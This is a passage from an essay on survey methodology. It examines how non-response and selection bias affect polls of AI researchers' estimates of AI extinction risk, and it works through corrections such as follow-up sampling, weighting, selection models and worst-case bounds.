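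Two other surveys of AI researchers appear to conflict with AI Impacts' results, but their questions were different. In the University College London survey of more than 4,000 people, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. Someone can think there is a 10% chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation. AI Impacts notes that this survey's response rate was 4%, and considers its methods worse in most other respects. The low response rate alone is no better a reason to doubt this survey than the 15% rate was to doubt AI Impacts' survey. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The increase from 34% may reflect the events of 2026, but the question was different, and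 the people who answered may also have differed.

Field's 2025 survey went to 1,090 people and had nearly the same response rate as the latest AI Impacts round. It received 111 answers, so a share near one half has a sampling margin of error of about 9 points, compared with 2.5 points for 1,580 answers. Any non-response bias adds to that error. Safety researchers were 9.3% of Field's sample. If they make up only 1% of the profession, their greater concern moved the average by about 0.15 on a five-point scale, which is too little to matter for the profession as a whole.

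### How far the results apply to the safety community

AI Impacts could leave extinction out of its invitation because most machine learning researchers don't associate it with a survey on AI progress. Members of the safety community would guess the topic at once, and many would recognise the organiser's name. A survey of this community therefore can't count on hiding its topic until people have decided whether to take part.

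Grace's most persuasive check also can't be used on safety researchers. It depends on a large group of respondents who have barely thought about the risk, and probably very few safety researchers fit that description. One could compare people who mainly forecast catastrophe with people who do narrow technical work and rarely consider the overall odds. But both groups chose the field, and their estimates may have influenced that choice.

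Safety researchers are enthusiastic about the AI Impacts survey, which is a reason to expect them to be over-represented among the machine learning authors who respond. This does not show whether the most enthusiastic safety researchers are also the most worried.

Demographic differences had little effect on the 2023 survey's results because the groups that answered at unusual rates were either small or only moderately different in their views. This does not carry over to a community of a few hundred people, where a single organisation with unusual views, such as MIRI, can change the result if its staff answer more readily than everyone else.

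## Survey designs that prevent or measure the selection

In a community of only a few hundred people, an organiser can list most members by name, write to each of them and track who replies. This allows several designs that don't work with an open link. These designs detect different parts of the selection, but none detects selection that happened before the organiser drew up the list.

### Closed lists

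When researchers survey a closed list, such as the staff of an institute, the alumni of a fellowship or the people registered for a conference, they know how many people are on it and can calculate a response rate. How much they can learn from the list about the people who didn't answer depends on what it records about them.

Surveys usually record little about the people who don't answer. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda on predicting AI, researchers invited 32 experts and 15 answered. Response rates hardly differed between academics (5 of 12) and people at non-profits (4 of 10). The researchers thought that more successful experts were slightly less likely to take part, but after looking at the published work of those who hadn't answered, they judged the sample broadly representative. But an expert's employer or citation count is weak evidence of how worried they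 are about AI.

Answers to an earlier survey are much more useful, because they exist even for people who ignore the later one. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate study with the same main title, re-invited all 352 machine learning researchers who had answered AI Impacts' 2016 survey. Only 84 (24%) replied, and the study found no significant link between demographic characteristics and replying. A stronger check would compare the 2016 estimates of those who replied with the 2016 estimates of those who didn't.

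A fellowship could build in this check by asking every applicant for their p(doom). Suppose it later surveys 400 alumni, half of whom had put the risk above 10% when they applied. If 120 of those 200 respond and 80 of the other 200 do, the worried alumni were 1.5 times as likely to respond, which gives the organiser a measured value of 1.5 for k.

A survey sent to a closed list still leaves out anyone not on the list. *Expert Survey* (2025), a survey on research priorities in AI reliability and security, invited researchers who had written key publications in 105 technical sub-areas and had a response rate of 10.6%. The organisers then wrote to 45 more experts in areas with few replies. This evens out the numbers between research areas, but within each area the most interested people may still have been the ones who answered.

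Tracking who has replied can also make people less frank. One remedy is a separate form on which respondents report only that they have answered, so the organiser knows whom to remind but not who said what.

### Naming or hiding the topic

AI Impacts sent everyone a vague invitation, which reduces the topic's influence on who responds but gives no way to measure it. To measure it, an organiser could invite a random half of the list to a survey on "the future of AI" and the other half to a survey on the probability of an AI catastrophe. The subject line is a good place to vary the topic. Keusch cites a 1997 study by Tuten in which people's interest in the topic announced in the subject line strongly influenced whether they opened an email or deleted it unread.

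Because the invitations are assigned at random, the two halves should hold similar views. Suppose that 40% of those who answer the vague invitation put the risk at 10% or more, and 50% of those who answer the explicit one do. The observed odds are 2 to 3 and 1 to 1, so naming the topic multiplied k by 1.5. The true share of worried people cancels out, so the experiment can't recover it. The result would be the same if k were 1 for the vague invitation and 1.5 for the explicit one, or 1.5 and 2.25.

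Naming the topic may also change what people say, as the partisan sponsors seemed to in the gun-control experiment. To limit this, the organiser should show everyone the same full description of the survey on its first page, which informed consent usually requires anyway. Some people who opened the vague invitation will leave there, and the organiser can count them.

The safety community may be too small for this design. With 100 answers in each half, the difference between 40% and 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 points. Detecting it reliably would take nearly 400 answers in each half. A survey of machine learning researchers could get that many, but the result might not apply to safety researchers, who would probably guess the topic from the sender's name.

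### Attaching names at random

An experiment with anonymity can test whether people with high estimates hide them. The organiser recruits everyone on the same terms, then promises confidentiality to a random half and tells the other half that their estimates will appear beside their names. Anyone may withdraw at that point.

Suppose each half has 100 people. In the confidential half, 30 give an estimate of 50% or more. In the named half, 20 withdraw, and 16 of the remaining 80 give 50% or more. Attaching names reduced the number of high estimates by 14, but some of the missing 14 people may have withdrawn while others may have stayed and given a lower number.

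A second version of the experiment separates silence from understatement. Everyone first gives an estimate in confidence, and the organiser then asks permission to publish it with the respondent's name. If 60% of people with estimates below 10% agree, but only 30% of those with estimates above 50% do, high estimates are less likely to become public. This version measures only silence, because respondents can't change the number they have already given. An organiser who wants to measure both needs to run both versions, with different people in each.

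In a small field, people may doubt that any survey is anonymous, because a respondent's employer, speciality and years of experience can be enough to identify them. Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, can hide a person's true answer even from the organiser. In one common variant, each person privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever they think, and those who get tails say truthfully whether their p(doom) is above 50%. If 60% of all answers are "yes", about 50 points come from heads and 10 from the half who got tails, so the true share is about 20%. A "yes" doesn't reveal anyone's view, because it may have come from the coin, but a "no" shows that the person's estimate is 50% or less, so this variant protects only people with high estimates. The coin also adds a lot of noise. With 200 respondents, the margin of error would be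 about 14 points either side.

### Following up a random sample of non-respondents

All of these experiments depend on people who respond. The most direct way to learn what the others think is to choose some of them at random and try much harder to reach them. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, by Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel, traces the method to a 1946 paper by Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz. Surveyors could send everyone a cheap questionnaire, then conduct expensive interviews with only a sample of those who hadn't replied. The American Community Survey does this on a large scale, according to NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Census Bureau contacts households by mail in the first month and telephones those who haven't replied in the second, then selects a subsample of the households it still hasn't reached.

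Suppose an organiser invites 1,000 people and 300 answer, with a mean p(doom) of 30%. The organiser picks 100 of the other 700 at random and telephones them until all have answered. Their mean is 20%. Since they stand for all 700, the combined estimate is

(300 × 30% + 700 × 20%) / 1,000 = 23%

The original figure was seven points too high. Pooling the 400 answers without weighting would give 27.5%, because the follow-up group would count for a quarter of the total instead of 70%. If the estimates in that group have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 23% figure has a margin of error of about three points.

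In practice, some people will refuse again. Suppose only 60 of the 100 answer the follow-up, and their mean estimate is still 20%. They stand for 420 of the original non-respondents, and the 40 who refuse stand for the remaining 280, whose views are still unknown.

| Mean among people who never answer | Overall mean without a follow-up (700 silent) | Overall mean after the follow-up (280 silent) |
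|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 16% | 20.2% |
| 20% | 23% | 23% |
| 40% | 37% | 28.6% |

The follow-up has reduced the uncertainty by 60%, but some remains. *Ratio estimation with subsampling the nonrespondents* (Rao, 1986) proposes estimators for surveys with a "hard core" of people who never answer, whereas Noelle-Neumann used the term for people who never go quiet. Any such estimator needs an assumption about how the people who never answer resemble those who do, and someone who refuses twice because the subject seems absurd may not resemble anyone who answered.

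The follow-up method can also affect the answers. People may give a lower number to a caller than on a form, which would look like a difference between early and late respondents. Phoning some of the original 300 as well would show whether calling changes the answers.

Following up a random sample of non-respondents is practical in the AI safety community because the groups surveyed are small. For non-response alone to explain the gap between Rob Bensinger's survey and Clarke and colleagues', the 73 people who didn't answer Bensinger would have needed an average estimate of about 13%, compared with 40% among respondents. Getting answers from a random 25 of those 73 would have shown the average for all 73 to within about eight points, easily enough to tell 13% from 40%.

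### Panels recruited before the question

A standing panel recruits people once and surveys them repeatedly. Members decide whether to join before they know most of the questions, so someone who wants to warn about extinction has less reason to join the panel than to answer a survey about extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute has run such a panel since June 2025. It invited highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and researchers at policy institutes (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of monthly surveys. Invited experts could also recommend others, and the institute asked them for two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which should make it harder for one social circle to fill the panel.

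Of the roughly 4,000 people on the recruitment lists, 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. The rate was 11% for the policy researchers and 3.5% for people in industry. Including experts who joined by other routes, the panel had 339 experts over its first three surveys. It also had 60 superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the original invitation list but 28% of respondents. By the odds rule, they were about 2.4 times as likely to take part as everyone else, a larger difference than any AI Impacts found between demographic groups. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents, so they were about 0.4 times as likely to take part. Both ratios are approximate because some respondents came from later lists or recommendations. People also counted as having ties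 to effective altruism if they identified with it, which the team could probably learn only from those who enrolled.

The definition covered anyone working on AI safety or existential risk, so the overrepresented group is probably more worried than the rest. Generous pay and a broad topic did not prevent the overrepresentation. The effect on the panel's mean p(doom) may still be modest. If people with these ties had a mean of 25% and everyone else 5%, doubling their share from 14% to 28% would raise the panel's mean from 7.8% to 10.6%.

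Most of those who joined seem to have stayed. Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves and by 4% between the second and third. The 23% figure is doubtful, since Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 277 experts, and a 23% fall from at most 339 would have left no more than 261. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first wave and the eighth, which ran in April and May 2026. They make up at least 66% of those who took the first wave.

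In the ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about catastrophe. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that, assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert gave a 10% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. Assuming slow progress, the median was 2%. These are not estimates of p(doom), since humanity could recover from such a disaster. Members could still skip that month's survey, but the institute has their earlier forecasts and could check whether those who skipped it had expected less from AI.

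Panels also lose members over time. The Dutch LISS panel loses about 10% of its members a year and recruits replacements from population registers every two years, according to *Births are difficult to predict* (2026). No such register exists for AI safety researchers. In a small panel, even a few departures can be mistaken for a change of opinion. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) followed museum professionals' views of AI for four years, as the panel shrank from 23 people to 19. One of those who left had been strongly resistant to AI, and the researchers warn that departures may have contributed to the apparent softening of attitudes. They also suspect that the yearly interviews led participants to pay more attention to AI. Experts who make monthly forecasts about AI may also come to think about it differently from colleagues who don't.

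### Asking directly who speaks up

A survey can test the three hypotheses about who speaks by asking respondents about their own behaviour. The following questions would be enough:

1. What is the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster by 2100?
2. How certain are you that this estimate is about right, from 1 (a pure guess) to 5 (very unlikely to change)?
3. In the past year, how often have you told colleagues or friends your estimate in private?
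4. In the past year, how often have you stated it publicly under your own name, and was it the same number?
5. What do you think the median answer to the first question will be among everyone invited?

The third question is there for comparison. People who never state an estimate in public may have no interest in the subject, but those who discuss it privately every week are probably holding back.

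| Hypothesis | Who states an estimate publicly | Answers from the follow-up sample | Guesses at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with high estimates speak up more | More people as estimates rise | Lower than the first answers | Mostly too high |
| People with extreme estimates speak up more | Most people near 0% and near 100%, fewest in the middle | Closer to the middle | No consistent error |
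| People with high estimates speak up less | Fewer people as estimates rise, although private discussion doesn't fall | Higher than the first answers, if worried people avoid surveys too | Mostly too low |

The organiser would test whether certainty affects speaking publicly more than the estimate does by comparing people who give similar estimates but differ in certainty. If people who are sure of their estimates speak publicly about equally often at 5%, 30% and 80%, and unsure people at each level speak less, then certainty explains more of the difference in who speaks than the estimate does.

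The guesses are the weakest evidence, since people may base them on their own circle of colleagues rather than on public statements. The questions also need careful wording, because guesses about others can be mistaken for respondents' own estimates. An early question to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress in 2030, and the institute at first reported the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. It revised its report after a reader objected, according to the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Asking for a respondent's own estimate and their guess about others on separate pages would make it harder to confuse the two.

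People may also misremember how often they have spoken publicly. With their permission, the organiser could search for their public statements and compare any published estimate with the confidential one. The comparison would detect people who speak up but understate their estimate.

About 300 answers would be enough to detect a large difference. If 30% of the third with the lowest estimates had spoken publicly, and 50% of the third with the highest, the 20-point gap would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The organiser would also need to follow up a random sample of the people who did not respond. If their estimates were lower than those of the people who did, worried people would be more likely to answer surveys, even if they were less willing than their colleagues to state an estimate in public.

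## Statistical corrections after the answers are in

Follow-up samples and randomised invitations can improve future surveys. Once a survey has closed, researchers can correct its published figures using only the answers received and whatever the organisers recorded about the people they invited. Most statistical corrections replace the missing answers with an assumption about the people who didn't respond, so their accuracy depends on that assumption.

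### Weighting to known totals

The most common correction is weighting, which counts some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known facts about the population. For example, a hypothetical community of 1,000 people has 300 highly engaged members and 700 less engaged ones. A survey receives 180 answers, two thirds of them from highly engaged members.

| Engagement | Share of community | Respondents | Their mean p(doom) | Weight of each answer |
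|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 120 (67%) | 30% | 0.45 |
| Low | 70% | 60 (33%) | 15% | 2.1 |

The unweighted mean is 25%. Post-stratification weights each answer by the group's share of the community divided by its share of the respondents, which gives a weighted mean of 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 15% = 19.5%. Weighting makes the mean somewhat less precise, because a few heavily weighted people have a large influence on it. The 180 weighted answers give a mean about as precise as 112 unweighted ones would.

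Raking is useful when an organiser knows how many members are highly engaged and how many do technical research, but not how many are both. It adjusts the weights until the sample matches the engagement totals, then adjusts them again to match the research totals. The second adjustment leaves the engagement totals slightly off, so the computer repeats both steps until the sample matches both sets of totals.

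Post-stratification assumes that within each group, people who answered hold the same views on average as people who didn't. Raking makes much the same assumption.

### When the estimate itself drives participation

This assumption fails if a person's estimate affects their decision to answer. Suppose that in the invented community, half of the highly engaged members estimate 40% and half 10%, while half of the less engaged members estimate 20% and half 5%. The true mean is then about 16%. If the more worried half of each group is twice as likely to answer as the other half, the responses produce the group means in the table. Weighting lowers the estimate from 25% to 19.5%, which is still more than three points too high because weighting corrects the balance between the groups but not within them.

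Political pollsters have the same problem. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) notes that members of online panels tend to be more politically engaged than the public, and that people may be more likely to respond when their candidate is doing well. By analogy, worried researchers might be more likely to respond in a month of alarming news about AI.

Weighting can also make an estimate worse. If engaged people are over-represented, which raises the mean, but sceptics at each level of engagement are keener to answer, which lowers it, the two errors partly cancel. Weighting by engagement removes only the first. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) reports a real case in which weighting increased the error. Statistics Norway had surveyed people about the first COVID-19 lockdown and could look up the employment records of everyone it had invited, including those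 who never replied. Among people offered the largest incentive, the survey overstated the share who had lost their jobs by 2.1 percentage points. Weighting the answers by age, gender, schooling and immigration status increased the overstatement to 4.6 points. The true share was about 9%.

The AI safety community also lacks reliable population totals for weighting survey responses. If highly engaged people made up 10% of the invented community instead of 30%, the weighted mean would be 16.5%, and if they made up 60%, it would be 24%. A fixed invitation list avoids this problem because it supplies its own totals. That is why the 2021 survey could be reweighted by MIRI's share of the people invited.

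### Late respondents as stand-ins

Organisers usually know when each answer arrived. If people who needed a reminder resemble people who never answer, the late answers give a hint of what the missing ones would have been. Armstrong and Overton (1977), in *Estimating Nonresponse Bias in Mail Surveys*, turned this idea into a formula by extending the trend between the first two waves of answers to a theoretical last respondent:

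L = A₂ + (A₂ − A₁) × (X₂ − X₁) / X₂

A₁ and A₂ are the average answers in the two waves, and X₁ and X₂ are the percentages of invited people who had answered by the end of each. For example, if 60 of 200 researchers answer the invitation, with a mean p(doom) of 35%, and another 40 answer after a reminder, with a mean of 30%, then X₁ is 30, X₂ is 50 and L is 28%. Assigning 28% to the 100 people who never answered gives an overall mean of 30.5%, compared with 33% among respondents.

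Armstrong and Overton tested the approach on published mail surveys, using the first two waves to predict the third. The trend gave the right direction of bias for 89% of the 63 items with a significant bias. On 53 items where the researchers had prior grounds to expect a bias, the formula cut the average error from 4.8% to 2.7%. These results are encouraging, but in nearly all the surveys the people in the third wave eventually answered, and people who never answer may be quite different.

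They also recommended extrapolating only where there is already reason to expect a bias. In their tests, three judges predicted the direction of the bias, mostly from the idea that interested people respond more. When the judges' consensus and the trend agreed on a direction, that direction was wrong for only one item in 39. This safeguard is weaker for p(doom), because informed people disagree about which way the bias should run.

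Late respondents can differ greatly from people who never respond. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2025) compares a mail survey about the 2020 American presidential election, which had two rounds of invitations, with the official turnout of 66.4%. Turnout was 87.9% among first-round respondents and 81.9% among second-round respondents, but the official figure implies that it was only 42.4% among nonrespondents. Treating nonrespondents like second-round respondents lowered the survey's turnout estimate from 86.2% to 84.2%, about a tenth of the necessary correction. The trend was in the right direction, but Armstrong and Overton's formula would have put turnout among nonrespondents at about 80%.

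A steady difference in willingness to respond can produce this pattern. In a hypothetical example, 600 of 1,500 invited researchers are worried, and their odds of answering each request are twice those of unworried researchers.

| | Worried | Unworried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the invitation | 300 | 300 | 50% |
| Answer the reminder | 100 | 120 | 45% |
| Never answer | 200 | 480 | 29% |
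| Everyone invited | 600 | 900 | 40% |

The share who are worried falls by only five points between the two waves, but it is another 16 points lower among people who never answer. An analyst who used the late respondents as stand-ins for them would estimate that 47% of everyone invited was worried, when the true share is 40%. So finding no such trend, as in the EA Survey, offers limited reassurance.

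Li and colleagues recover the missing figure by assuming that opinion has the same effect on the odds of answering at both requests. In the example, only one split of the 1,500 researchers fits the four counts of answers under that assumption, and it is the correct one, 600 worried and 900 unworried. Li and colleagues also applied the method to the election data, combined with census figures on age, education and other characteristics, and estimated turnout at 66.5%, which was almost exactly right. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 55% to 78%, and the survey can't confirm the assumption. Small changes in the counts can also change the estimate a lot. In the example, if ten of the 120 unworried people who answered the reminder had been worried instead, the estimated worried share would have been 50% instead of 40%. Surveys of safety researchers are too small for this method because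 they get a few dozen late answers at best.

### Selection models

Economists often correct for selection with a method from Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*. It describes the decision to answer and the answer itself in two linked equations. Applied to p(doom), a simple version is:

A person answers if a + bZ + U > 0

The person's estimate is Y = m + V

Z is 1 if the organiser sends reminders and 0 otherwise, and b is the effect of the reminders on willingness to answer. U stands for everything else that affects willingness. The unknown mean estimate of everyone invited is m, and V is how far a particular person's estimate lies from it. If worried people answer more readily, U and V are positively correlated. When both follow normal curves, the average among people who answer is

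m + ρσλ

Here ρ is the correlation between U and V, and σ is the standard deviation of estimates. The factor λ depends only on the response rate. It is about 1.40 when 20% of people answer, 0.97 when 40% do, and zero when everyone does. An ordinary average is therefore biased by ρσλ.

If a survey treats everyone alike, its single average and response rate aren't enough to estimate m and ρσ separately. The organiser also needs something that affects whether people respond but not what they believe. Randomly assigned reminders are a good candidate, because the people who get them should hold the same views, on average, as the people who don't. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 researchers, 100 of the 500 without reminders answer, with a mean p(doom) of 34%. Of the 500 with reminders, 200 answer, with a mean of 30%. The four-point difference corresponds to a change in λ of 0.43, so ρσ is about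 9.2. Since λ is 0.97 for the group with reminders, m is 30 − 9.2 × 0.97, or about 21%.

The method in effect draws a line through two points and extends it to a 100% response rate. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the 21% figure has a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points, even with 300 respondents. The normal curve also describes p(doom) estimates poorly, since they can't go below 0% or above 100% and people favour round numbers.

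Surveys of academics have used randomised recruitment on a much larger scale. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) reports a survey emailed to 131,672 people, with reminders and incentives varied at random, which 4,388 completed. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) reports completion rates of about 1.9% without any reminders or incentives and 4.5% with the full set. Even with the full set, the model has to extrapolate to the more than 95% who didn't finish.

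The Norwegian survey provides a direct test because it randomly assigned a chance of winning about $110. In the records, 57% of the people invited had a job before the lockdown, compared with 65% of participants. Heckman's model gave an estimate of 83%, so the correction tripled the error. Dutz and colleagues attribute this to two kinds of non-participant. Some saw the invitation but declined because the incentive was too small, and nearly all of those persuaded by a larger incentive had jobs. The model therefore estimated that the most reluctant people were the most likely to have jobs. But others had probably never seen the invitation, and they were less likely than participants to have a job.

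A p(doom) survey could go wrong in a similar way. Reminders mainly reach researchers who overlooked the first email, and those researchers may hold the same views as the people who answered it. Sceptics who read the invitation and deleted it would still be missing, so the estimated selection would be small. Dutz and colleagues got closer to the truth with a model that uses both incentives and reminders to separate the two kinds of non-participant.

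Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb (2024), in *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses*, show that an organiser can correct for nonresponse bias without randomising reminders if the survey's records show who had answered by each request. The method works only if people's answers and their willingness to respond don't shift systematically over time, and if the reminders don't influence what people say. On a synthetic version of the Norwegian data, its confidence intervals contained the true value for five of six variables. There was so much AI news in 2026 that answers or willingness to respond could have shifted systematically even in a few weeks between reminders.

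Reluctance to take part in a survey can also show in how people answer. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) uses signs of reluctance, such as a respondent's rating of the interview, to estimate how people who refused would have answered. In an American election survey from 2024, this correction substantially changed the results for life satisfaction but hardly changed those for views of the economy. A p(doom) survey could likewise ask respondents how close they came to ignoring the invitation, though researchers would still be inferring the views of people who refused from those of people who nearly did.

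### Worst-case bounds

It is possible to assume nothing about the people who didn't answer and work out the lowest and highest results that their answers could have produced. If R is the response rate and Q is the share of respondents above some threshold, the share among everyone invited lies between

R × Q and R × Q + (1 − R)

The lower limit is the share of people above the threshold if all nonrespondents are below it, and the upper limit is the share if they are all above it. Armstrong and Overton gave the same limits in a footnote, and the economist Charles Manski has developed the approach since 1989.

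In Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey, 44 of about 117 people answered, and their median answer to the second question was 30%. If exactly 22 of them gave 30% or more, the share of everyone invited who would do so is between about 19% (22/117) and 81% ((22 + 73)/117), depending on the views of the 73 who didn't answer. The mean was 40% among respondents, so the mean for everyone invited is between 15% and 77%. The median for everyone invited could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because more than half of them didn't answer. In the survey by Clarke and colleagues, 75 of 135 people answered, so the median for everyone invited must lie between roughly the 11th and the 91st percentile of the published answers.

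The width of the range for a share equals the non-response rate, so a larger survey with the same response rate doesn't narrow it. *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies this to a 2024 poll with 1,532 respondents and a response rate of 1.4%. Among voters who chose one of the two main candidates, the poll put Donald Trump at 54.4%, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, the result is 50.1% plus or minus 49.3 points.

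Outside information can narrow the range. Tudball, Hughes and colleagues (2019) use facts about the whole population to do this. In a field as small as AI safety, an organiser could also search for published estimates from people who did not respond to the survey. If ten of Bensinger's 73 non-respondents had publicly given estimates of 30% or more and 15 had given lower ones, the range would narrow from 19–81% to 27–68%. This assumes that people's public estimates match what they would have told the survey in confidence.

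### Reporting the result under several assumptions

Worst-case bounds include implausible cases, such as every non-respondent being certain of catastrophe. Weighting assumes that respondents and non-respondents in the same group would give the same estimates on average. Sensitivity analysis is a practical middle course that reports the result under a range of plausible differences between respondents and non-respondents.

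Dominitz and Manski do this by assuming a limit on the gap between respondents and non-respondents. If support for Trump was between zero and ten points lower among non-respondents, their estimate becomes 49.5% plus or minus 5.1 points, and his lead is no longer clear. If the people who didn't answer Bensinger's survey would have averaged between zero and 20 points lower than those who did, the mean for everyone invited would lie between 27.5% and 40%.

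For shares, the natural quantity to vary is k, the response rate of people above the threshold divided by the response rate of everyone else. The odds rule divides the observed odds by k to get the corrected odds, which are then converted back to a share. The table below applies this rule to three published results. It includes values of k below 1 in case people with high estimates were less likely to answer.

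| Assumed k | Bensinger: 30% or more | Latest AI Impacts round: 25% or more | 2026 summit: 70% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 41% | 26% |
| 0.67 | 60% | 35% | 21% |
| 1 (as published) | 50% | 26% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 19% | 11% |
| 2 | 33% | 15% | 8% |
| 3 | 25% | 10% | 6% |

Readers can choose the row they find most believable. For a survey with a vague invitation, 0.67 to 1.5 is a reasonable range, which matches Christiano's starting assumption. For a survey that announces its subject, the range should extend to at least 2.4, because people with ties to effective altruism were 2.4 times as likely as others to join the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. An organiser should choose the range before seeing the results, because it is easy to pick one afterwards that leaves the headline result unchanged.

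A report should also state the value of k that would overturn each conclusion. This is the observed odds divided by the odds at which the claim becomes false. For the latest AI Impacts round, the observed odds in the table are 26 to 74. The claim that more than a tenth of machine learning authors put the chance of extinction at 25% or more becomes false at odds of 1 to 9, so overturning it would take a k of about 3.2. The claim that at least half of the people Bensinger invited put the risk at 30% or more fails as soon as k exceeds 1. The weaker claim that at least a quarter of them did holds up to a k of 3.

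Bensinger's lower limit of 19% would require that all 22 people above the threshold answered and only 22 of the 95 below it did, which gives a k of 4.3. Anyone who finds that implausible can reject the limit without claiming to know the true value.

When a survey recruits through several channels, the analyst can let each channel's response rate vary separately. Rethink Priorities sketched such a model for the EA Survey, with an average response rate of 40% for each channel and a 90% range from 15% to 80%. The model would combine these uncertainties into a range for the final result. Rethink Priorities called the response-rate range ad hoc and said the hardest part is judging how strongly response rates in similar channels, such as LessWrong and Slate Star Codex, are correlated.

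### Matching the method to the source

| Method | Data it needs | Selection it can remove | Open-link census | Survey of named researchers | Collection of public statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | Known totals for the target population | Differences in response between the weighted groups | Poor: no reliable totals | Good, using totals from the invitation list | Poor: no totals and few statements |
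| Comparing early and late respondents | The date of each answer and reminder | Part of the selection by reluctance, if the trend continues among the silent | Weak: late respondents may simply have found the link late | Useful for the direction of bias, not its size | Unsuitable |
| Selection model | Reminders or payments that change participation but not opinion, and many answers | Selection by the estimate itself, if the model is right | Unsuitable: no record of who ignored the link | Possible for machine learning authors; most safety surveys are too small | Unsuitable |
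| Worst-case bounds | The response rate | None, but they show the most that non-response could change | Unsuitable: no response rate | Good, though the range is often wide | Possible only against a fixed list of names, and very wide |
| Sensitivity analysis | The published result and a plausible range for k | Whatever amount the reader assumes | Good, with a wide range for k | Good, with a range based on earlier surveys | Limited: it misses people who understate their views |
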